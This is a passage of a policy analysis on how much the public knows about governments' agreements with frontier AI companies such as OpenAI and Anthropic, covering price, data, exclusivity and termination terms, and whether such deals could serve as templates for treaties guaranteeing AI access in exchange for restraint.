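On October 14, Darren Carabott, an opposition MP, asked Malta's economy minister, Silvio Schembri, to put a copy of the OpenAI agreement before parliament. Schembri refused on November 3, saying it contained confidential and commercially sensitive information. The Maltese-language newspaper Illum reported the exchange in *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*, and noted that Schembri had not disclosed the agreement's financial value, commercial conditions or specific obligations in his answer.

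Schembri offered to let Carabott read the agreement in confidence. An MP who accepted could find out whether the price was reasonable or whether OpenAI could withdraw the service, and might then press the minister harder. But he could not tell voters what he had read, so they would have to take his word that the terms were acceptable. A confidential reading also would not help another government compare its own offer with Malta's.

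Given the refusal, Malta's agreement probably contains commercial terms, such as a discount or a minimum purchase, because a memorandum like Britain's or Australia's would include hardly anything commercially sensitive. The agreement could still leave important questions unresolved.

Without the price clause, it is unclear whether Malta agreed to pay per user or a flat fee, so the cost is very uncertain. ChatGPT Plus normally costs US$240 a year. At that price, subscriptions for all 574,000 eligible people would have cost about US$138 million. Subscriptions for the 32,000 who finished the course would cost at most US$7.7 million before any discount. But if Malta agreed to pay a flat fee for the whole population, low take-up would save the government nothing and make the cost per user much higher.

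Emerging Europe mentions a €100 million fund from the budget speech of the previous October. This is not the price of the OpenAI deal, since the speech came seven months before the announcement and the fund may cover other things. Emerging Europe also pointed out in May that neither Schembri nor OpenAI's representative had explained what would happen in the second year. When the first subscriptions run out in mid-2027, the government could keep paying, or people could pay for themselves or return to the free version.

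Access is tied to Malta's electronic identity system, so the programme can link a person's use to a national identity record. That makes data handling more sensitive than for an ordinary ChatGPT account. The public terms do not make clear whether OpenAI receives any identity data or only confirmation that someone is eligible.

Microsoft also takes part in Malta's programme, so OpenAI is not the only supplier. Emerging Europe nevertheless contrasts Malta with Estonia, which opened talks with two AI developers from the start. The contrast is partly fair, because Microsoft's Copilot has relied heavily on OpenAI's models, and having two suppliers may therefore protect Malta less than it seems to.

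### Estonia's schools programme

Estonia's agreement with OpenAI is older and covers fewer people, but the public knows more about its data terms. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would provide ChatGPT Edu to all students and teachers in the country's secondary schools. The programme, AI Leap, was to begin that September with 3,000 teachers and 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11, according to THE Journal's *Estonia to Roll Out ChatGPT Edu for all Secondary Schools* (2025). Euronews (2025) reported that the government hoped to add vocational schools and another 38,000 students a year later.

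Use grew more slowly than that. According to Fintech Baltic, the education minister, Kristina Kallas, told Politico in May 2026 that about half of the 20,000 students were using a new learning platform developed with OpenAI. She expected the rest to join over the summer. OpenAI's web page about its work with national education systems gives a higher figure of more than 30,000 students, educators and staff in Estonia in the first year. That total covers universities as well as secondary schools, so it does not show how many school students were using ChatGPT Edu.

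The best evidence on data terms comes from The Innovator, which interviewed Riin Saadjärv, head of education technology at Estonia's education ministry. It reports that OpenAI and Google had to sign data management agreements with the government. The companies may not train their models on student data, and they must store data from the programme in agreed data centres. The Australian and Maltese records lack such specific promises. The account leaves out how long the companies may keep students' conversations, whether their staff can read them, and what Estonia can do if it suspects a breach. A ban on training is also hard for a customer to check, because the training happens on the company's own computers.

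Estonia kept its options open to companies other than OpenAI. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* says that talks had begun with OpenAI and Anthropic and that the ministry planned to involve others. Google joined later. The ministry also negotiated with Mistral, but Saadjärv said its product could not yet offer what Estonia wanted. She added that Estonia would negotiate with any European company whose model met its criteria. By her account, Estonia's choice was limited by the products available rather than by a clause in its contract with OpenAI.

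The price OpenAI charges is not public. *Estonia Expands AI in Schools With ChatGPT Edu Rollout* puts the programme's budget at €3.2 million, rising to €6 million in 2026, but does not split the sum by supplier. Dividing €3.2 million by the 23,000 planned users gives about €139 each. That is a poor estimate of the licence price, because the programme also has to train teachers and pay for other tools, and private partners may contribute money or services outside the budget. OpenAI might be charging very little to get a first national customer in education.

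A requester would also have to work out which body holds the contract. The government and private partners set up a foundation to run AI Leap, while The Innovator describes the data agreements as being with the state. The licence terms and the data terms may therefore be in different documents, held by different organizations. Universities also make their own arrangements. The University of Tartu's *ChatGPT Education* page gives the dates of its agreement with OpenAI (December 5, 2025 to December 5, 2026) and notes that licences go mainly to employees for now. It omits the price and what happens to users' accounts if the university doesn't renew.

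### Greece, the United Arab Emirates and restricted models

As Australia prepared to negotiate with OpenAI, its officials relied at least partly on the company's public announcements to learn what other governments had agreed. The Department of Finance's *Ministerial Meeting Brief* (2025) was prepared in September 2025, before the finance minister met OpenAI's chief strategy officer. It summarises the company's recent deals with six countries and, for each one, refers the minister to an announcement on OpenAI's website. The department redacted several other paragraphs, so officials may have known more, but nothing in the readable part suggests that Greece or Estonia had shared its contract with Australia.

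The summary describes Greece's agreement of September 5, 2025, as a memorandum of understanding involving the Onassis Foundation, a Greek charity. The memorandum covers ChatGPT Edu in secondary schools, and AI access and credits for small businesses and startups. The summary doesn't give the number of users, the price, the data rules or the exit terms. If the foundation pays for some of the access, a search of Greek government spending would miss that part.

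The United Arab Emirates deal mainly concerns Stargate UAE, a data centre project that OpenAI announced on May 22, 2025. According to the Australian summary, the deal would also "expand secure access to advanced models", in coordination with the US government. The summary gives none of the four terms. Some news sites reported at the time that everyone in the UAE would get ChatGPT Plus for free. This is best treated as unconfirmed, because the summary contains no such promise and OpenAI described the Malta programme a year later as a world first, which would be hard to explain if the UAE had already done it.

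Less is public about Kazakhstan's arrangement with OpenAI. On its education page, OpenAI lists the country in a first group of partners, along with Jordan, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago, but does not say whether each has signed a contract or a memorandum.

The UAE deal's coordination with Washington shows that the buyer and the company may not be the only parties whose consent matters. This is clearest for models with strong hacking abilities, which companies offer only to approved users. The European Union had an offer of access to Anthropic's Mythos before the June export controls interrupted it, but no allied government appears to have published an agreement for such a model. Price, data handling, exclusivity and termination are all "not public" for this kind of access. Whether the US government has to approve each new version before an ally can use it is also not public, though an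 ally might want to see that term most.

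## What is public and what is missing across the cases

The table grades 17 arrangements by how the public knows each term. Similar agreements made by one government share a row, as do successive OneGov offers from one company. An asterisk means the public knows how long the agreement runs but not how either side could end it early.

| Arrangement | Price | Data handling | Exclusivity | Termination |
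|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK memoranda (four) | Full text published | Full text published | Full text published | Full text published |
| UK and Google Cloud | Official summary | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| GOV.UK assistant pilot | Official summary | Official summary | Not public | Official summary* |
| GOV.UK Chat | Not public | Official summary | Official summary | Not public |
| UK Ministry of Justice, ChatGPT | Official summary | Official summary | Not public | Official summary* |
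| OneGov, OpenAI | Official summary | Official summary | Official summary | Official summary* |
| OneGov, Anthropic | Official summary | Official summary | Official summary | Official summary* |
| Pentagon prototype agreements (four) | Official summary | Released with redactions | Official summary | Official summary* |
| Claude Gov through Pentagon partners | Not public | Official summary | Not public | Not public |
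| OpenAI's classified-network deal | Not public | Not public | Official summary | Official summary |
| Other classified-network agreements (seven) | Not public | Not public | Official summary | Not public |
| CAISI testing agreements (five) | Not public | Official summary | Official summary | Not public |
| White House review framework | Not public | Press report only | Official summary | Not public |
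| Australian Treasury, ChatGPT | Official summary | Not public | Not public | Official summary* |
| Australia and Anthropic, memorandum | Full text published | Full text published | Full text published | Full text published |
| Malta and OpenAI | Not public | Not public | Official summary | Not public |
| Estonia and OpenAI | Not public | Press report only | Official summary | Not public |

Some of these grades took judgement. OpenAI's published surveillance clauses don't count as data handling because they limit what the military may do with Americans' information, not what OpenAI may do with the military's. The Pentagon prototype agreements get an asterisk even though their announced durations conflict. The table leaves out the EU's access to Mythos and the Greek and Emirati deals with OpenAI, which would mostly add "not public" cells. It also leaves out British purchases whose notices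 don't name a model supplier, which would add prices.

### Testing the patterns

The public knows something about price in 9 of the 17 rows, compared with 12 for data handling and 12 for exclusivity. Price probably seems more public than it is because governments like to announce prices. For example, GSA (2025) advertised xAI's Grok models at $0.42 per agency, and a British notice on Contracts Finder (2025) gives £84,000 for four months of Google's AI and machine learning services. But the public does not have both a unit price and the full rules for changing it in any of the rows.

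The figure for exclusivity also overstates how much is public. In most of those 12 rows, the only evidence is that the government deals with several suppliers or says it is free to, which does not rule out weaker commitments such as priority.

Termination is the least published term if bare end dates don't count. When they do count, termination is public in nine of the 17 rows, the same number as price. When they don't, it is public in only three. Two of those are memoranda that contain no rules for ending early, and the third is OpenAI's remark that it could terminate over a breach. No row has a public clause that sets out who may end access, on what grounds and with how much notice, with the possible exception of GSA's standard AI clause, which is public but may or may not be part of the OneGov deals.

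The result also holds if each agreement in a shared row is counted separately, except for the successive OneGov offers. Of the resulting 33 agreements, the public knows something about exclusivity in 28, data handling in 22, price in 15, and termination terms other than an end date in 6.

Governments publish less of the wording of binding contracts than of memoranda. Ten rows in the table are, or very probably are, supply contracts: the three British products, the two OneGov rows, the four Pentagon rows and the Australian Treasury's purchase. None of these contracts is public in full, whereas Britain and Australia published all five memoranda in the table. However, six of the ten contract rows include an official price figure, while none of the memoranda sets a price.

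Legal form doesn't fully explain which terms are public, either. The British government told The Stack that its Google Cloud partnership is not a commercial contract, yet the text is not public. Meanwhile, some binding terms are online. Google Cloud (2026) has terms for British public buyers on a government marketplace, under which it is the "controller" of what it calls Service Data. In data protection law, a controller decides why and how to process personal data. But the terms refer to an order form, and outsiders would need the completed form to know what a particular department bought.

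Lawsuits produced text that nobody had volunteered, but little of it concerned the four terms. Litigation determined the grades of two of the table's 68 cells. The Intercept's suit led to the release of the information-sharing provision in the Pentagon's prototype agreements, and Anthropic's suit produced the sworn statements about who can see military prompts. Protect Democracy's suit has not changed any cell so far. Only The Intercept's suit has made public the wording of any of the four terms in a binding agreement covered by the table. All the other "full text" and "redacted" grades belong to memorandums.

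These counts rest on very few cases, so a difference of one or two rows means little. The choice of cases also biases them, mostly towards openness, because a deal gets into the table only if somebody announced it, published it, sued over it or talked to a reporter. There are presumably other deals that nobody has found. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, describes one that was nearly missed, a $3.5 million contract that people could view on the federal procurement site only after logging in. He calls it OpenAI's largest public payout from the US government.

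Eight of the rows are American and five are British, so the counts also reflect those two countries' disclosure laws and press coverage. The Pentagon's four rows are included partly because of a public dispute with a supplier, which is unusual for military software.

### How reliable each route is

An official summary is usually right about what it includes, because the other party and the press can catch a false figure, but nobody checks it for omissions. According to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), GSA's OneGov page lists three terms of the second OpenAI deal that the agency's press release leaves out: "most-favored pricing protections", a requirement that OpenAI give GSA data on usage and savings, and a checkpoint after one year.

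A most-favoured pricing clause normally promises the buyer that comparable customers will not get a better price. It is a substantial part of a price term, and a reader of the press release alone would not have known that it existed. (The page apparently summarizes the clause without quoting it, so which customers count as comparable is still unclear.)

OpenAI's account of the same deal, *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), adds that ChatGPT Enterprise does not train on customers' business data, and that every verified government body can get Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's service for cyber defenders, at half price. *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 40% discount extends to state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Each party advertises the terms that suit it, so both parties' summaries are worth reading.

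A redacted contract has an advantage over any summary because its visible words weren't written for the public. But the government chooses which words stay visible, and the document may be the wrong version. The dispute over the "minimal refusal rates" page that The Intercept obtained shows how serious the second problem can be. There is no such dispute over the prototype agreements' information-sharing provision, so that text deserves more trust.

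Unnamed sources have been more reliable about events than about wording. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) drew on such sources to reveal that the March surveillance clauses were still unsigned, which OpenAI's own page did not disclose. The anonymous accounts of the White House review framework are still unverified, except that the government later confirmed that a written text exists. The confusion over whether Claude cost $1 per user or per agency suggests that even a named reporter working from a public web page can get a term wrong.

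A company may quote its agreement word for word and still leave out terms it prefers not to discuss. OpenAI quoted several paragraphs on permitted use, which its critics were asking about, but nothing on price.

### The study of vendor self-disclosure

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) provides some systematic evidence on what companies disclose voluntarily. It examines the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions that American state and local governments ask AI vendors to complete. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, designed the form and keeps a public registry of the answers.

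The researchers analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers independently scored the forms on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, and settled disagreements by discussion.

Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. They did worst on the information a buyer would need to check the product. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, for answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". On testing, the paper reports 22 lowest scores in one place and 21 in another. Of the 21, 18 mentioned a way of measuring performance but gave no results. None of the vendors that reported results used a publicly available dataset, so nobody else could repeat their tests.

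The interviews suggest why vendors gave incomplete answers on the form. Many treated it as advertising, and some were afraid of competitors. "Everything's FOIAed," one told the researchers. Others could not answer fully because they had built their product on another company's model and did not know how that company had trained it.

The study is only indirect evidence about frontier AI contracts, because it covers technical facts rather than price or termination, and its vendors sell to local governments. Its scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, not whether the disclosures were true. The sample was also recruited through the coalition, whose members had already opted in to disclosure, so other vendors may well disclose less. But the pattern matches OpenAI's extract quite closely. OpenAI was forthcoming about what the military may use its models for, but left out most of what an outsider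 would need to check the arrangement.

Kuehnert and colleagues think even a vague answer on the forms can start a useful conversation, because an agency that reads "high accuracy" can ask how the vendor measured it. This helps a buyer during a negotiation, but members of the public can ask only through an information request.

### Absent terms and withheld terms

A term that is not public may be absent, meaning the parties never wrote it, or withheld, meaning it is in the signed text but the public can't read it. If a contract has no termination clause, general contract law and procurement rules fill the gap, and a lawyer can look those up. But if the clause is secret, nobody outside the agreement knows which rule applies.

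Readers can confirm that a document lacks a term only if they have its full text, and the term may still appear in another document. The British memorandum with Google DeepMind includes no price for Gemini, but DSIT and the company agreed in it to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer, which would need its own price. Similarly, Anthropic says the GOV.UK assistant builds on the company's 2025 memorandum, which contains no terms for the assistant.

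A redacted contract can still show that a term exists if the term's heading is left visible. The "System Oversight" heading in OpenAI's Pentagon contract shows that the parties included something about oversight, but not whether it gives OpenAI any power. The "Mission Models" heading is less informative, because the redaction hides whether the negotiators deleted the phrase about minimal refusals or kept it.

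Other forms of release omit the headings too. The Australian Treasury removed whole pages from its emails with OpenAI. A press release doesn't show where anything was left out, so a reader can't tell whether the agreement lacks a clause or the press office left it out as uninteresting.

Even when a price is not public, readers can sometimes infer that one exists, as with Claude Gov, which somebody presumably paid for. They cannot infer that an agreement has an exclusivity or early termination clause, because a contract can work for years without either.

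A company's failure to mention a term is also stronger evidence that the term doesn't exist when the company had a reason to disclose it. OpenAI was under heavy criticism when it described its Pentagon deal, and a strong negotiated right to suspend the service would have helped its case. It mentioned only an ordinary right to terminate over a breach. This omission makes a special exit clause somewhat less likely, though confidentiality could also explain it.

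Information requests often fail to reveal the terms of agreements because of how people word them. In September 2025 someone asked the UK Department for Culture, Media and Sport for full copies of all its access agreements, memoranda and contracts with several technology companies, none of them a frontier developer. The department refused the whole request on cost grounds, so its response does not show what terms any such agreements contain (*FOI2025/08916*, 2025).

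In Scotland, a requester asked the narrower question of whether a framework contract for cloud services required data to stay within a specified jurisdiction, and requested a copy of the clause if so. *Cloud Platform Service*, the Scottish Government's published response, says that the contract has no such requirement. The government could confirm this without releasing the contract. An American requester would find it harder to get such an answer, because FOIA gives people a right to records but does not oblige an agency to answer questions about them.

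## Whether undisclosed agreements can serve as treaty templates

Treaty lawyers usually look for an agreement that already works and copy what they can. Someone drafting a guarantee of AI access would find five published memoranda with hardly any terms, and a larger number of supply contracts that outsiders cannot read in full. How much that matters depends on what the guarantee has to promise.

### What the proposals would guarantee

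In most of the proposals, a state accepts limits on AI in return for some of its benefits. The proposals differ on how much the state gives up.

The most demanding proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to AI far smarter than humans. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a measure of the arithmetic used in training. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that. Members could go on using existing models, and the coalition could attract reluctant states with "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use".

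*AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on the treaty text from the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, adds that members could also threaten to stop outsiders from renting their chips or using their models over the internet. Few new frontier models would appear because the United States and China would also stop developing them, so a member would care more about keeping its existing access than about getting the latest release.

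O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, asks for less. A member would regulate frontier AI at home and help keep high-risk systems away from non-members, but it would not have to give up frontier development. In return, the states that profit most from AI would share the benefits. Recipients could choose from subsidized access to frontier models, help with adapting them, reserved computing capacity to run them, training for local staff, and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to help write these commitments. He also wants the commitments designed so that a state cannot collect the model weights, leave the agreement and build on those weights.

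Other versions put an institution or an alliance between the state and the supplier. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop models and distribute them. Membership would reward countries for regulating AI more strictly or limiting military AI. Amodei, whose company would be one of the suppliers, proposes a coalition of democracies that shares chips freely among its members and gradually admits other countries that meet its standards. He lists benefits such as faster drug approvals and mutual defence, but not guaranteed access to models like Claude.

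In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the Geneva-based ICT4Peace Foundation, Stauffacher (2026) argues that most countries will reject any binding regime that lacks an access commitment. He wants access to be "real, funded, and early", preferably through open models that countries can adapt, shared regional computing centres and public money for more open models. Countries using open models would depend much less on suppliers' promises, because nobody can switch off a model they have already downloaded. But countries that want the strongest closed models would still need someone to promise them access.

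*Sharing the AI Windfall*, which considers how the US government could trade AI benefits for cooperation, has the most useful list of what such a promise must settle. The US could share a model one to three generations old, restrict what it answers, monitor its use, slow it down, or keep the power to revoke access. A supplier could do all of these and still truthfully claim to provide "access". *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) lists customers' similar fears, including data theft, service restrictions, withheld capabilities and unfavourable terms of trade.

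In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) argue that a broken promise can leave a state worse off than no promise. A state that expected access to foreign AI may have cut its own AI investment, and it can't quickly rebuild what it gave up. They conclude that such deals will probably need "commitment and accountability mechanisms".

### Testing a sample promise

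Suppose a treaty promises a state access to the same models as the supplier state's domestic customers, within 30 days of release, at no higher price, and with 12 months' notice before any cut-off. Each of these terms needs more definition and more evidence than is apparent.

What a promise of "the same models" requires depends on which domestic customers are used for comparison. In June 2026 the American public could use Fable, but only approved organizations could use Mythos. If the comparison is with the public, a company could withhold its strongest model from a treaty state and still keep its promise.

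The state would also have to check that it is getting the model it was promised. It could send identical test questions through its own account and an ordinary American one, then compare accuracy, refusals and speed. This should expose a large difference but might miss a small one, because a model's answers vary anyway. A company that recognized the test could also give it special treatment.

Existing agreements are of little use as models for treaty wording because phrases such as "frontier models" in the $1 Claude offer and "priority access" in Google DeepMind's British memorandum have no public definition.

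The 30-day deadline needs a definition of release. Suppose a company gives a model to approved American partners on March 1, sells it to everyone in America from June 1, and supplies the treaty state on June 20. The company will count 19 days from the public launch, but the state can count 111 from the release to partners. A public launch date is easy to observe, but a private release may not be. The closest public wording is the 30-day limit on government review in Executive Order 14409, which doesn't oblige anyone to deliver a model abroad.

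There is a small record of how access agreements have worked in practice. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave European organizations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos 5 on June 2. The organizations lost access ten days later and regained it on July 1.

On those dates, Anthropic would have met the 30-day deadline, since Europe had the model before its June 9 release and regained access five days after the first American organizations did. Anthropic would have failed the notice requirement completely. The dates are uncertain, however, because Europeans may have started with an earlier version of Mythos. Some international partners may also have waited beyond July 1, since Anthropic was still negotiating with Washington over them when the controls ended.

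"No higher price" also needs a comparison group. If the list price were $10 per million tokens, an American business without a discount would pay $10, and a federal agency with OpenAI's 50% discount would pay $5. A treaty state paying $10 would pay the same as the business but twice as much as the agency. The state can look up the list price, but not the prices large customers have negotiated.

The nearest known precedent is the most-favoured pricing clause in GSA's second OpenAI deal, whose text is not public. That clause could hinder a treaty. If it entitles GSA to the lowest price OpenAI gives any government, a cheap rate for a poor country might force OpenAI to lower GSA's price too.

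Equal prices may still be too high for poorer countries. Dennis and colleagues calculated that processing a million input tokens and a million output tokens with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $18 in early 2025, or roughly 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices for a given level of ability have tended to fall since then, but a treaty meant for poorer countries would probably need a subsidy or a price tied to income.

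The notice period is the easiest term to check, but checking it helps least because a state discovers a breach only after it has lost the service. Partial cuts are harder to detect. A company might slow the service, block a category of requests or retire a model that a ministry depends on, and the treaty would have to specify which of these count as a cut-off.

The promise must also bind the supplier state, because the June 2026 suspension came from export controls that no company could waive. No public agreement in the cases above contains such a commitment.

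A year's notice also conflicts with enforcement. O'Keefe would let the members expel a state that breaks the rules and cut it off from frontier AI. If a state began a secret training project, 12 more months of guaranteed access to the best coding models would help it finish. The treaty would need an exception for serious breaches. Someone other than the supplier would have to decide when a breach has occurred, because otherwise the supplier could avoid the notice period by accusing a state of one.

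| Element | What the state must observe | Usable public wording | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same models | What each group of domestic customers gets, and how its own service compares in tests | None; the known phrases are undefined | Anthropic's $1 offer excluded Opus |
| Within 30 days | The first release to any domestic customer, including approved partners | None on delivery abroad | A few uncertain dates for Mythos in Europe |
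| No higher price | Prices after discounts for a named group of customers | A mention of a most-favoured clause, without its text | None |
| 12 months' notice | The date of notice, partial restrictions and orders from the supplier state | None that binds the supplier state | Same-day suspension in June 2026 |

### Copying, checking and judging

Secrecy hinders the drafting itself least. Commercial lawyers routinely write price-matching clauses and notice periods, and a competent one could turn the sample promise into treaty language within days. They could also use some public text. GSA's drafts of its standard AI clause include a ban on training with government data, which a treaty could borrow almost word for word.

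A drafter can't invent evidence that a supplier has accepted a particular term. If a company tells a small state that no customer gets 12 months' notice, the state can't contradict it. The Australian Treasury was in roughly this position when it asked OpenAI to change its contract. A single published contract with a strong notice clause would help a government in this position more than a well-drafted model clause that nobody has signed.

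Publishing the treaty would not be enough for a state to check compliance. The promises on models, timing and price all compare the state with domestic customers, so it would need information about their contracts, and it would have only its own. Even if the treaty and the state's supply contract were both online, the state couldn't tell whether an American bank had got the model earlier or paid less for it.

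Past performance is the hardest to judge, because that takes both the text of a promise and a record of what happened. The public knows a good deal about the June suspension, but without Europe's written terms, if there were any, outsiders can't tell whether it broke a promise or was explicitly allowed.

Secrecy hurts reliable suppliers as well as their customers. *Sharing the AI Windfall* puts a record of honouring commitments first among the ways the US could make its promises credible, ahead of outside verification and penalties. But a company or government can't cite the promises it has kept as evidence of its reliability if those promises are secret.

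Publication alone doesn't make a promise useful, though. Under Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states that gave up nuclear weapons can take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. This promise is public, but nobody can measure compliance with it, since a supplier can always argue that it shared as much as was possible. Stauffacher notes that much of the Global South thinks the nuclear powers under-delivered.

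The UN target for rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid is easy to measure. In 2023, only five of 31 countries exceeded it, according to Dennis and colleagues. The precise wording didn't make the others pay, but it let every recipient see who had paid, which is useful to know before making concessions in return for another promise.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey doubt that access alone is enough, even under a well-worded treaty. They want Sweden and other mid-sized economies to pool their computing power and train frontier models together, which would give members access to their own models and a say in how to build them. This is nearly the reverse of an access-for-restraint treaty. It would be hard, since by their figures Europe has about a tenth of America's operational AI computing power. But a state that can't judge a supplier's record has more reason to consider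 pooling.

### When governments have to publish

Governments have accepted more openness for treaties than for contracts. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires members to register every treaty and international agreement with the UN Secretariat, which publishes them. States cannot invoke an unregistered agreement before a UN body, including the International Court of Justice. States don't register everything, and the Secretariat may choose not to publish the full text of some minor technical agreements. But a multilateral treaty that offers AI access in exchange for restraint would be too important to fit that exception.

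American law also covers some non-binding documents. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 originally required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of international agreements that had not gone to the Senate as treaties. Congress widened the Act in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*. The State Department must now also report "qualifying non-binding instruments", explain the legal authority for what it reports and publish much of it.

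The wider rules took effect in September 2023. *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* describes the earlier exclusion of non-binding agreements as a potentially large loophole. Such agreements are now covered if they could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy. A memorandum between the United States and another government about access to frontier models might well meet that test. So could any written understanding with the United Arab Emirates underlying OpenAI's deal there, though nobody has established that one exists.

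Company contracts fall outside both systems. Article 102 doesn't apply to Malta's agreement with OpenAI because a company cannot conclude a treaty, and the Case-Zablocki Act doesn't apply because the US government is not a party. Only Malta's own publication rules therefore affect whether a Maltese minister can keep the agreement secret. CAISI's testing agreements do involve an American agency, but the other parties are AI companies, and the Act mainly concerns dealings with foreign governments and international organizations.

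The parties could easily hide the substance of a public treaty by promising access "on terms set out in supply contracts", registering that sentence with the UN and leaving the price and notice period in the contracts. To prevent this, the treaty would have to contain the minimum terms and override any contract that offers less. The supplier state would also need a domestic law requiring its companies to comply, since a treaty doesn't ordinarily bind a private company directly.

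AI negotiators could copy how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) separates public rules from confidential data. The agency publishes its safeguards agreements, which set out what inspectors may check to verify that a state isn't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Many of these agreements follow the same published model. The agency also publishes general conclusions each year, but it keeps inspection data and the details of nuclear plants confidential.

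### Keeping terms secret from the public but not from inspectors

AI suppliers and their customers have good reasons for some secrecy. A contract may describe how a company detects misuse or where it runs a government's models, and those details would help an attacker. Competitors can learn something about a company's costs and strategy from detailed prices.

Secrecy can also help a poorer customer bargain. A company may give a low-income country a 90% discount only if its richer customers never hear about it. If the treaty makes that price public, European finance ministries will ask for the same one, and the company may not offer it to anyone.

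But these reasons for secrecy justify withholding some clauses much more than others. A hacker probably couldn't use a 12-month notice period, and a competitor would probably learn little from a ban on training with a customer's data. They are also reasons not to publish the terms to everyone, but far fewer people need to check whether a supplier is keeping its promise.

Governments already show secret terms to limited groups, as Malta's economy minister offered to do for one MP. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)* describes older American rules under which the president could send a sensitive agreement to just two congressional committees, which had to keep it secret. Such readers can object in private but have limited means of checking whether the supplier is complying.

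An inspector could do more. For the price promise, it might work like this:

1. The treaty names a comparison group, such as all government customers in the supplier state.
2. The company gives the inspector its contracts and invoices for that group.
3. The inspector calculates the lowest price after discounts and compares it with the treaty state's price.
4. If the treaty state paid more, the company refunds the difference.

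The state would get its refund without seeing anyone's contract, but the amount would still reveal some information. If the state paid $10 per million tokens and got back $4, it would know that somebody pays $6. The inspector could make that price harder to infer by combining the refunds for several models into one annual credit.

The inspector could also publish totals, such as how many of the year's new models reached treaty states within 30 days. Over time, these would form a record of performance, which private supply contracts don't create. A state deciding whether to join could consult that record as well as the supplier's assurances.

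The nuclear comparison is weak here because IAEA inspectors mostly visit states that have promised not to build weapons, while an access treaty would need inspectors to check both the states that promise restraint and the supplier. The US government would have to let an international body read its companies' contracts and perhaps question officials about export controls. It might refuse, and a state offered the treaty would then learn something about how firm the US promise of access was.

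Some designs reduce the need to trust the supplier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two ways for an American-led partnership to supply its allies. Users could connect directly to the model, or the partnership could transfer it to a licensed organization in the allied state to serve local users. An order from the US government would not automatically stop service from a local copy, though the licence might still let the government demand the copy back.

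*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a proposed kind of secure hardware that would enforce rules on how people use AI chips. A supplier could put a model on another state's secure devices so that the supplier could never retract it and the state could use it in complete privacy. The state would then no longer need a notice period for that model, but it would still need the supplier to deliver the next one.

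Permanent access also worries O'Keefe, because a state could break its own promises and keep the model. The hardware might limit the damage by stopping the state from copying or retraining the model, if it worked as planned against a government with the time and money to attack it. *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes a less ambitious option, escrow, in which the supplier state would deposit something valuable with a neutral party and lose it if it broke the agreement. The deposit could be a year of prepaid computing capacity, which might be worth about as much to the customer as a year's notice.

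### What happened with COVID-19 vaccine contracts

Governments recently bought COVID-19 vaccines, an essential good, from a few powerful companies under mostly secret contracts. Transparency International's *For Whose Benefit?* (2021) examined sales contracts for the world's 20 leading vaccines up to March 2021. Buyers and developers had published only 6% of them through official channels, or 11 out of 182 according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank. (The report's press release gives the share as 7%.) Only one contract was published without redactions. In most of the others, the redacted terms included the price per dose and the delivery timetable, which correspond quite closely to the price and 30-day promises in the sample treaty.

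As with military AI, the public learned most of what it knew about the vaccine contracts from leaks and investigative reporting, Transparency International found. The prices that emerged for AstraZeneca's vaccine were lowest in the richest countries. The average across contracts was $6.26 in high-income countries, $6.72 in lower-middle-income countries and $7.81 in upper-middle-income countries such as South Africa. On average, upper-middle-income countries paid 25% more than high-income ones.

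That doesn't prove that secrecy raised the price, because rich countries ordered early and in bulk, and some had helped pay for development. The averages also cover only the contracts whose prices became known. Still, the figures are evidence against expecting confidential bargaining to reliably get poorer customers a discount. The company and the country may both say they got a good deal, but the country can't know whether it did when other buyers' prices are secret.

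A court case eventually made South Africa's Covid contracts public. The Health Justice Initiative, a campaign group, had asked the health department for them, and the department refused. It argued that the confidentiality clauses it had signed barred it from releasing anything without the manufacturers' consent, according to Fin24's *Cough up the Covid contracts* (2023).

In *Health Justice Initiative v Minister of Health and Another* (2023), Judge Anthony Millar of the Pretoria High Court rejected this on August 17, 2023. He held that the government had a constitutional duty to act accountably and called the public interest in disclosure "self-evident", as allAfrica reported. His order covered the negotiating records as well as the contracts. The health department had until August 31, but the Health Justice Initiative let it deliver the negotiating records by September 29, according to the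 group's *Judgment on contract transparency in the public procurement of Covid-19 vaccines* (2023). Bizcommunity's *SA Health Ministry hands over confidential Covid-19 vaccine contracts* confirms that the first set of contracts arrived.

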